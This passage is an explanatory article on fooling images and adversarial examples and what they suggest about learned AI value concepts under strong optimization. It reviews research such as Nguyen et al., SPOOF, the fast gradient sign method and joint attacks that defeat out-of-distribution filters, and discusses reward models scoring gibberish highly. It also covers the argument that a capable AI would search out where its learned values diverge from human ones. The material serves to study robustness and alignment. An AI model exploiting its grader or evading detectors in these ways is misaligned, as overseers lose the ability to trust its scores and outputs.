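# Fooling images and adversarial inputs as evidence about learned value concepts under optimization

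## What it means to search against a learned concept

An image classifier takes a picture and scores how well each of a fixed set of labels fits it. A training procedure derives the scoring rules from labeled photographs, without anyone writing them by hand. Good classifiers do well on ordinary photographs, but since 2013 researchers have kept finding pictures that they badly mislabel. Adversarial examples are photographs altered so slightly that people still see the same kind of thing. Fooling images, the other main type, look like static or wallpaper to people, but classifiers still label them with near-certainty. Such pictures rarely turn up by accident, so people have to search for them, usually with a program that keeps altering a picture as long as the classifier's score goes up.

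AI safety researchers took an interest in fooling images because a similar failure might affect an AI's values. An AI system that acts for people needs some internal stand-in for what humans consider good. If it learns that stand-in from data, much as a classifier learns its concept of a bird, it has a learned value concept. If the classifier's concept diverges from the human one when something searches hard for the input it scores highest, the value concept might diverge under a similar search, and a capable AI might itself carry out that search.

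### Scores, confidences and gradients

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per label, the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a typical network of the time. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. One picture goes in and 1,000 scores come out. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into confidences, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

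P(c) = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + … + exp(S(1000))]

Here S(c) is the score for label c and P(c) is the confidence. Suppose a toy classifier with three labels gives a picture scores of 5 for "bird", 2 for "plane" and 1 for "kite". The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives confidences of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

Subtracting 100 from all three scores leaves the confidences unchanged. Confidence therefore measures only how a label's score compares with the others, and a high value need not mean that the picture closely resembles a bird. With 1,000 labels, if 999 of them score 0, a score of about 11.5 on the last one gives a confidence of 0.99. Without a label for "none of these", the confidences for a picture of static must still add up to 1 across the available labels.

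Training starts from arbitrary values for the weights, the network's millions of adjustable numbers. For each photograph, a loss function measures how badly the network did, commonly as the negative logarithm of the confidence it gave to the correct label. A confidence of 0.936 gives a loss of 0.07, and one of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs.

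The engineers then test the network on photographs they held back from training. The network of Simonyan and colleagues put the wrong label first on 39.7% of these photographs and left the right label out of its top five on 17.7%. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had reported slightly higher error rates in 2012, 40.7% and 18.2%, for a single network of similar design, and later networks do far better. All such error rates are averages over natural data, meaning inputs of the kind the model trained on, which nobody produced by searching against it. Natural data make up a tiny fraction of the network's possible inputs. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits.

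The calculation that yields a gradient for the weights also yields one for the pixels. Hold the weights fixed, ask how much the bird score would change if each pixel got slightly brighter or darker, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the step as

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

where x is the picture, f the score to be raised and η the size of the step. It is training turned around, with the picture moving while the network stays still. In the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis observes that one and the same property makes neural networks trainable and lays them open to attack.

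The image a search produces depends heavily on what the search is allowed to do. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and maximized S(c) − λ‖x‖², where S(c) is the network's score for class c and λ sets the weight of a penalty on large pixel values. This produced strange composites in which a person can still make out aspects of the class. They maximized the score rather than the confidence because a search can also raise the confidence by lowering the scores of other classes, and the images were less striking when they tried that. Zhu and Cangelosi report that an unrestricted search over raw pixels typically ends in high-frequency noise, which strongly activates the network but means nothing to people. They then represented the image as a sum of waves, randomly jittered, scaled or rotated it before each of 1,000 steps, and ran the search on four networks. For "ladybug", all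 four produced red and black spotted patterns.

Search pressure is how hard a process selects for a high score. It increases with more steps, more candidates, or fewer restrictions. Searches against the same network can produce both noise and ladybug spots.

### When two concepts diverge

A concept is defined here by the inputs that fall under it. The human concept of a bird picture covers the pictures that people would call pictures of birds, and a model's concept covers those that it labels "bird". This definition leaves out how people and models arrive at their labels, which is useful because experiments can compare the labels directly. The human concept has no sharp boundary, because people disagree about odd cases.

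Concept divergence occurs when a model and people agree on which natural inputs fall under a concept but disagree on other inputs. Davis describes the worry as training a machine to recognize birds and getting one that recognizes a "squiggly alien set" of pictures that includes obvious non-birds and excludes obvious birds.

An ordinary test can miss this completely. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about giving language models exams written for people. The examiner asks a few questions and infers the rest of what the test-taker understands. That inference is sound only if those who misunderstand the subject do so in the ways people do. A model that misunderstands it in unfamiliar ways can pass without having the concept.

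### One non-bird in a million

Invented numbers can show how searching for the highest score turns a rare error into a certain one. Suppose one natural input in a million is a non-bird that the model scores at 1.0, while true birds score at most 0.99 and all other non-birds score lower still. This model is superb by any ordinary standard.

Suppose one in a million natural inputs is a non-bird that a model scores 1.0 as a bird, and nothing else scores that high. If an engineer tests the model on 10,000 random natural inputs, the expected number of these non-birds is 0.01, so about 99 such tests in 100 will contain none. If somebody uses the same model to find the best bird picture among 10 million inputs, the expected number is 10, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. If there are any, the search will return one of them, because they score highest.

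| Inputs searched | Expected non-birds scoring 1.0 | Chance that the top scorer is a non-bird |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The model and its error rate are the same in every row, but picking the top scorer from a larger pool makes a very rare error almost certain to be selected.

The result depends on where the errors fall in the ranking. If the non-birds had scored 0.98 and many birds had scored 0.99, the search would have returned a bird however large the pool was. Ties also matter. If one input in a thousand were a bird that also scored 1.0, the pool of 10 million would hold about 10,000 such birds and 10 non-birds, and a random choice among the top scorers would pick a non-bird only about once in a thousand times. The search reliably fails when wrongly scored inputs make up all or nearly all of the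 top scorers.

Choosing from a pool of natural inputs is also a mild form of search. A thousand gradient steps can produce pictures that no collection of photographs would contain, and the test result doesn't measure how common errors are among those pictures.

### The argument in steps

Replace "bird" with "good outcome" and the example becomes an argument about AI. Davis gives it in short form: a function that judges actions correctly almost always on natural inputs is still unsafe as the guide for an enormous search over unnatural ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, holds a version of it too. In a remark quoted by Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Yudkowsky predicts that a system will get some terms of its values roughly right in training, "but their max outside the training distribution is way different" from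 what its makers hoped. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. On natural data, the model's verdicts match people's.
2. A search for inputs that the model scores highly finds inputs on which the model and people disagree.
3. A learned value concept is the same kind of object as a classifier's concept.
4. A capable optimizer searches for whatever its learned value concept scores highest.
5. So the optimizer ends up where the concept and human values disagree.

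This conclusion is weaker than some that others have drawn. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, reconstructed the case that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the AI's favorite world is "basically valueless according to humans" and the AI is powerful enough to bring it about. The conclusion in step 5 is only that the two disagree at the place where the search stops. It leaves open how bad that place is and whether the optimizer could get there in the real world.

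The first two premises can be tested on a trained model by measuring how often it agrees with people on natural data, then running a search and looking at the results. The conclusion follows only on the strong reading of premise 2, in which the inputs on which the model and people disagree rank highest, as the non-birds did. Premise 2 must also remain true as training improves, which was already disputed in a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to go on leaving "weird squiggles" for a powerful intelligence to find. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that with enough data and a large enough network, training on the attacks themselves would probably work.

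Premise 3 connects the two halves, and experiments can test only part of it. Reward models learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers, so they are learned concepts of something like "good answer". Researchers can attack them as they attack classifiers, and in 2026 some turned out to score gibberish above good answers. Values in the wider sense are harder to compare with birds, because a person can tell whether a picture shows a bird by looking at it. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People rank a world low when its news pictures show mass graves, but they don't notice the killing in worlds where it goes unreported, so the AI may conclude that they mind only the coverage. Its rankings would match theirs on everything they saw, but people also care about much that they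 will never see. So for values, even premise 1 is ambiguous, since it could mean agreement with people's judgments or agreement with the facts that those judgments are about.

Some learned concepts may also diverge from human ones more than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay by Del Rivo, starts from the premise that an agent's goals are defined in terms of its own model of the world, so a machine with the goal of making paperclips must first represent paperclips. Del Rivo thinks that as systems improve, their concepts of everyday things such as dogs and chairs will probably not drift away from human ones, but their concepts in physics and mathematics very likely will. It is unclear which group "good" belongs to.

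Premise 4 is about agents, and no experiment on a classifier tests it directly, because a classifier doesn't search for anything. In those experiments, the researcher uses a separate program to search for inputs, with a high score as the only aim. For the argument to apply to AI systems, something other than the researcher has to do the searching. An agent that plans might search through possible actions for the one its own value concept scores highest. The search might also happen earlier, during training. FAR AI notes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for aligning an AI rely on other learned systems to help, and when such a helper supplies the score in training, the training process is itself a search for whatever the helper scores highly. In both cases, the learned component that supplies the score is a grader.

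The most contested part is whether a planning agent would treat its own value concept as a grader. Carlsmith contrasts sorting unusual cat pictures correctly with making the most cat-like picture possible. Carlsmith's intuition is that a somewhat inaccurate concept is good enough for the first task, since nothing is optimizing against it, while the second requires a much closer match. Premise 4 is that a capable optimizer's relation to its values is like the second task.

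## Unrecognizable images labelled with near-certainty

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an early test of the argument's second premise, that a search for high scores finds inputs on which the model and people disagree, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They took networks that label digits and photographs well and searched for the images those networks would label most confidently. They coined the name "fooling images" for the results.

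### The 2014 search

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would fool two networks. LeNet is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It was trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection, and mislabels 0.94% of the test digits. AlexNet is the 2012 ImageNet network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. The top label from the copy used here was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

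The main search used an evolutionary algorithm, which requires the network's confidences but not its gradients. For each label, the algorithm archives the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step, it picks an archived image at random, alters it randomly and runs it through the network. If the altered image receives a higher confidence for any label than the image archived for that label, it replaces that image.

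Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two image encodings. The direct encoding stores every pixel as a separate number and starts from random static. The pattern-producing encoding stores a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its color. The formula combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so one change to it can alter the whole picture, and the results tend to be symmetrical or repetitive. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used such formulas to breed recognizable pictures by picking the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for those pictures was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The second search could therefore, in principle, have found images that both people and the network recognize, and Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped it would.

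For each of the ten digits, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations (rounds of alteration and selection) to produce static that LeNet labeled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The patterned images also reached 99.99%. They had more strokes, but people still could not read them as digits.

AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although 45 labels had an image at 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs when its top label was right (86.7%) and far above its median when that label was wrong (33.7%).

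Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the pixels, much as Simonyan and colleagues had, but they raised the network's confidence in a class rather than the class score. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, they reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable images. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognizable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%.

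### What the patterns had in them

The search produced very diverse images, though it might have returned nearly the same image for every label, since earlier work had shown that changes too small to see can switch a network's label. Many of the images contained a real cue. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "remote control" had a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Someone who knows the label can often see why the network assigned it. The search only had to produce features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 labels, so it got no reward for adding the rest of the ball.

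Many of the patterns repeated their cue many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, confidence fell slightly in many cases, so the extra copies had been adding evidence. They concluded that these networks tend to learn small and middle-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object, since a network that had learned the structure should be less confident in an image with endless rows of buttons. This makes the divergence less strange than the static-like images suggest. AlexNet's concept of a baseball included something that people also associate with baseballs, but it gave too little weight to how the parts fit together.

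Some of the cues were common to several networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested the images evolved against one network on the other. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same top label 64% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance, but both networks were at least 99% confident for only 6% of the images. On digits, the figures were 46% and 27%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, about one image in five carried over. When the search used the average confidence of three differently designed networks, it still found images above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels after 4,000 generations.

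Fooling images that got high confidence were hardest to find for dog and cat labels. ImageNet has many breeds, so AlexNet had trained on far more pictures of dogs and cats than of most things, and more data may have given it a better concept of them. But the confidences across all labels must add up to 1, and an image that looks somewhat like a Japanese spaniel also raises the scores of other spaniels. That competition alone could explain the low confidence. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and only the first would suggest that more data can improve learned concepts in general.

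### Retraining on the fooling images

Adding fooling images to the training data under their own label did not protect digit classifiers from new ones. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images, trained a new network, evolved images against that network, added 1,000 of those, and continued until they had trained 15 networks. Error on ordinary digits stayed at about 1% or less. The median confidence of new fooling images fell to a low of 72.5% in one round but was 99.15% for the last network, even though fooling images made up a large share of the training set by then.

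Retraining worked better on ImageNet than on digits. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterned images under a fooling label, about seven times as many as an ordinary label has, and trained a second AlexNet. The median confidence that the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on photographs. They suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. When they gave the retrained network 70 Picbreeder pictures that people can recognize, it put 45 of them under the fooling label. It had learned what formula-made pictures look like rather than which pictures are unrecognizable. Retraining worked against this kind of search, but there is little reason to expect it to work against one that makes images in another style.

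### The 2025 repetition

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is much deeper than AlexNet but also scans the image for local patterns. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and learns how they relate. On AlexNet with the original settings, they got 90.81% for patterned images and 25.89% for static, close to the 2014 figures. They also ran both searches for longer and added one of their own.

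Their own simple search, also called SPOOF, starts from a black image and makes 50,000 attempts to change it. Each attempt picks a pixel and one of its three color channels at random, gives that channel a random value, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the target label goes up. The finished images are almost entirely black, with between 1% and 4% of the pixels changed.

| Search | Tries per label | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
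|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterned | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Static | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Static | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

*Median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet labels, from Gupta and colleagues.*

In 2014, AlexNet seemed fairly resistant to static. The two rows for static show that with about six times as many tries, the median confidence rose from 26% to almost 100%. The network had not changed, so it had seemed resistant only because too few images had been tried.

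Which network is easiest to fool depends on the search. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three, was the quickest to fool with static and with SPOOF, which passed a median confidence of 95% after 13,700 tries. AlexNet was the easiest to fool with patterns. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with the two longer 2014-style searches, but SPOOF still reached a median of 98% on it. The medians don't show some of SPOOF's failures. Its mean confidence was 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, so many labels stayed well short of certainty, while the mean on ViT-B/16 was 99.4%.

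Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with 10,000 fooling images under an extra label, with mixed results. On static, ResNet-50's median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the other two networks stayed above 99%. On patterned images, the median fell from 90.8% to 84.0% for AlexNet and from 79.5% to 75.4% for ViT-B/16, but rose from 51.6% to 60.1% for ResNet-50. SPOOF still reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks, though it needed three times as many tries as before. These defenses were weaker than the one that cut AlexNet's median to 11.7% in 2014. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores, and left the features unchanged.

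### Why confidence ignores how strange an input is

A leading hypothesis, from Nguyen and colleagues, is that their networks label unrecognizable images with near-certainty because they are discriminative models. Such models learn p(label | input), the probability of each label given the input. Training sets boundaries that divide all possible images among the labels, and the region labelled "baseball" can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. A generative model also learns what inputs are like, so it can supply p(input), a measure of how common an input is.

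The problem shows up even with a single number as the input. Suppose x comes from class A or class B, which are equally common. Values from A follow a bell curve centered on +1, values from B follow one centered on −1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

At x = 1, the center of class A, the confidence in A is 88%. At x = 10 it is about 99.9999998%, even though only about one member of A in 9 billion billion is that large.

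The classifier is correct that if x came from A or B, A is overwhelmingly more likely. But anyone who saw a value of 10 would suspect a third source or a broken instrument, and the formula allows only for A and B. A search for the highest confidence will therefore make x as large as it can. Checking p(x) would reveal the problem, because it is more than 400 million billion times lower at 10 than at 1.

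Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks can also label images with near-certainty when they are far from the training data. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks made of ReLUs and ordinary weighted sums divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. In that region, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax turns this gap into a confidence that approaches 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two labels have exactly the same slopes in a region.

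The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. They typically had to multiply random noise by about 8 to reach 99.9% confidence, which took the pixels out of range. After they clipped the values back into range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the noise images.

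The theorem is only part of the explanation. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that it doesn't apply to networks with layer normalization, which rescales the internal features and so keeps the scores bounded. Vision transformers use layer normalization, yet SPOOF fooled one of them, ViT-B/16, more easily than the other networks. Bounded scores can still differ enough to produce 99.6% confidence, and fooling images don't have to be far away in the theorem's sense.

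Rashid and colleagues give ReLU networks an extra "none of these" label whose score depends on the squares of the internal features. As an input is scaled up, this score grows quadratically while the other labels' scores grow only linearly, so they can prove that the extra label scores highest for almost any input scaled up far enough. The proof doesn't cover inputs closer to the data, where how well the extra label works depends on the examples used to train it.

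Hein and colleagues changed the training instead. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise images, which rose to 100% when a search could adjust each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered its average confidence to 10%, the minimum possible with ten labels, but the search could still raise it to 98.5%. They then trained on the worst noise that a search could find near each noise image. After this training, the search could raise average confidence only to 11.2%, and the network lost no accuracy on photographs. This is a much better result than retraining on a fixed batch of fooling images. The improvement did not extend to all unfamiliar images, since average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different labels, stayed at 76.4%.

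### Would modeling the input help?

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues proposed also modelling p(input) and discounting the confidence when p(input) is low. They couldn't test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to it.

Learning what each class looks like does not by itself prevent near-certainty on unrecognizable inputs. The example with two bell curves used the exact distribution of each class and still gave near-certainty at x = 10, because Bayes' rule compares the two classes and ignores how improbable x = 10 is under both. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found the same problem in a digit classifier made of ten generative models, one per digit, and fixed it by adding a small constant to each class's likelihood before comparing them. In the bell-curve example, adding 0.001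 to the height of both curves leaves the confidence at x = 1 at 88% and lowers it to 50% at x = 10.

Schott and colleagues tested digit classifiers by starting from random noise and using gradient ascent to search for images that a model would label with at least 90% confidence. They found unrecognizable images that met this threshold for both an ordinary network and one that had gone through adversarial training. Their own model labelled no unrecognizable images with that much confidence, and it still classified 99% of the test digits correctly.

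In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) searched for images that one model confidently labels a 3 and another a 7, and did the same for other pairs of digits and models. Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. When both models were discriminative, most of the images were meaningless to people, even if one of the models had been trained on a varied set of non-digits. When one was discriminative and the other generative, the image was almost always a readable digit, and it matched the generative model's label. This is good evidence that the kind of model matters, and that an intensive search doesn't have to produce unrecognizable images.

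Photographs are much harder. A first attempt by Schott and colleagues on CIFAR-10 labelled only 54% of the test images correctly. Golan and colleagues tested a hybrid network on the same dataset, trained both to label photographs and to model their distribution. It predicted the judgments of 60 viewers better than any other model they tried, but worse than the viewers predicted one another. On ordinary photographs alone, a purely discriminative network predicted the viewers' judgments best.

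One could also keep the discriminative classifier and put a separate model of p(input) in front of it as a filter. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a serious problem with this. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then measured the probability it assigned to photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures scored 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where lower means more probable. The filter would therefore have rated the house numbers as more probable than new CIFAR-10 pictures, even though it had never trained on house numbers. Two other types of generative model gave the same result.

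Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced much of this to simplicity, since these models assign higher probability to plainer pictures. The models always assigned random noise a lower probability than real photographs, but assigned images of a single flat color a higher one about 98% of the time. A p(input) filter should therefore catch the static images of 2014, but SPOOF's nearly black images are much closer to the flat ones and might well pass. Serrà and colleagues corrected for simplicity by subtracting the image's compressed file size. The corrected measure separated flat images from photographs perfectly, though it was much weaker on pictures that resembled the training data.

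*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives a more basic reason not to rely on high probability, which is that the most probable input can be one that practically never occurs. Suppose 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has, are drawn independently from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The single most probable point has all of them at 0, but real draws nearly always lie at a distance of about 55 from it, because there is far more space at that distance than near the center. The paper proposes checking whether an input's probability is close to the usual value for training data, and flagging the input if its probability is too high or too low. This caught several of the cases that the plain filter had missed.

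All of these tests used inputs that nobody had optimized against the filter. A filter is also learned, and a search can target it and the classifier together. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested this on a filter that flags unusual internal features rather than improbable pixels. He altered CIFAR-10 photographs until people could hardly recognize them, while a small ResNet still assigned the original label with a confidence of nearly 1. In a pilot with five viewers, recognition fell to about 8%. The filter flagged every one of these images when the search targeted only the classifier. When the search also targeted the filter, detection dropped to 0%, the network still assigned the original label at least 99% of the time, and the changes to the photographs were as large as before. A second filter, fitted to separate data that the search had not used, did no better.

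## Changes that flip the label and changes the model ignores

A search can start from a photograph that the model labels correctly instead of from static or a blank canvas. As the search changes the photograph, the model and people can disagree in two opposite ways. The model is oversensitive if its label changes while people still see the same thing, and excessively invariant if it keeps its label when people see that the picture now shows something else.

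### Photographs relabelled as ostriches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported oversensitivity in networks that otherwise did well. They took a correctly labelled image x and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a wrong label l of their choice. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they minimized

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

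while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network is confident in the wrong label, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They adjusted c to make the change as small as they could while still getting the wrong label.

This worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

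The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. In small digit-recognition networks, an adversarial distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. With random noise about 16 times as large, accuracy was still 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits. Testing a network on images with random noise would therefore have missed the problem.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The pockets would be so improbable that no picture in a test set falls in one, but so densely spread that almost every picture is close to one, much as every number is close to a fraction.

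### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that needs no pockets. Take a classifier with two labels whose log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a confidence p, are just a weighted sum of the pixel values:

log-odds = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the log-odds, each change lowers them by ε times the size of that pixel value's weight. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the log-odds fall by ε·m·n in total.

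A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255, a single brightness step, the log-odds fall by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A confidence of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, so the new log-odds are −2.96 and the new confidence is 5%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value goes up or down at random, the typical shift is only about 0.015, and the confidence hardly changes. A change in the worst direction produces a shift √n times larger, which is 388 times here. This explains why noise is a poor test and why large pictures are more vulnerable than small ones. With the same weights, the worst direction would produce a shift of only 0.03 for a 784-pixel digit. This is consistent with the much larger distortions that the digit networks needed,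 though those networks also differed from AlexNet in other ways.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. If so, an attacker can treat the network as linear around a given picture and take a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the picture, J the training loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel's gradient is positive or negative. This fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation, while the 2013 search needed many. With ε = 0.25, which leaves digits easy to read, a digit-recognition network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, another network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered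 images, with an average confidence of 96.6%.

The method also raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%, so depth can't be the root of the problem. A very non-linear model, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned center, got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Such units generalize poorly, though, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried other models non-linear enough to resist attack, they couldn't train them to a low error rate.

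The strict form of the linear explanation has since failed a direct test. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within each of its many regions, so the strict form requires a picture and its altered version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a line in the attack's direction crosses more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The looser claim, that many small changes add up to a large one, is consistent with this result, because a score can keep falling as its slope changes. Neither version explains why training produces such weights. One answer is that the patterns do predict labels on new data, and theorists are still working on others, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

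### One attack, many networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits in half, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third on the other. The smallest changes that always fooled the first network caused error rates of 26.2% in the second and 5.9% in the third, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%.

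This is hard to explain with pockets, since separately trained networks would need to have them in the same places. The linear account only requires the second network to have roughly similar weights. Suppose its weights are as large as the first network's but have the same sign for only 60% of the pixel values. The changes to those values lower its log-odds, and the changes to the other 40% raise them. The net shift is a fifth of 5.9, or about 1.2, and the confidence falls from 95% to 85%. Moving each value by five brightness steps instead of one restores the full shift, much as enlarging the changes did in the experiment.

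Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled one of the deep network's adversarial examples, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a very non-linear model. They concluded that the deep network behaves much like a linear classifier trained on the same data, though this doesn't account for all of the shared errors. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers another reason. Averaging the changes computed for many networks reduces the noise and can reveal shapes that people recognize, such as a frog, which suggests that the networks share some meaningful features.

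Adding more networks is a weak defense. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. The combined network's error rate was 91.1% under an attack on all twelve and 87.9% under an attack on just one. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that slightly altered images still mislead leading commercial vision-language models in 2026.

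### Different pictures with identical scores

An image classifier has to ignore many differences between pictures. Its label for a dog shouldn't change when the light is dimmer, and a classifier that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 class scores can't preserve every detail. Each picture therefore shares its scores with a vast number of others. The classifier is excessively invariant if some of those pictures show a different kind of object.

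Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that makes such pictures easy to produce. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture contains, and it can run backwards to recover the picture exactly. The network uses 1,000 of these numbers as its label scores and ignores the rest when choosing a label. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 labels. The network was competitive, with a top-label error of 29.5% on ImageNet against 24.7% to 30.4% for four others. The researchers also used a gradient search to get the same result on an ordinary ResNet-152, with approximately equal scores.

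In the digit experiments, a second classifier trained only on the unused numbers did better than the original one. Those numbers therefore contained information about what the picture showed, although the network's label did not depend on them.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual loss function. Once a few features are enough to predict the label on the training data, using more of them hardly lowers the loss. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each training digit, at a position that revealed the label. A ResNet made no errors on the training data, but it got 73.8% of the test digits wrong when they removed the pixel. In a second version, a background texture revealed the label, and shuffling the textures led to 87.8% errors, even though the images in both experiments always contained the digits.

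They then penalized their reversible network whenever a second classifier could predict the label from the unused numbers. This reduced the network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test, but it still misclassified a large share of easy digits.

### When resistance goes too far

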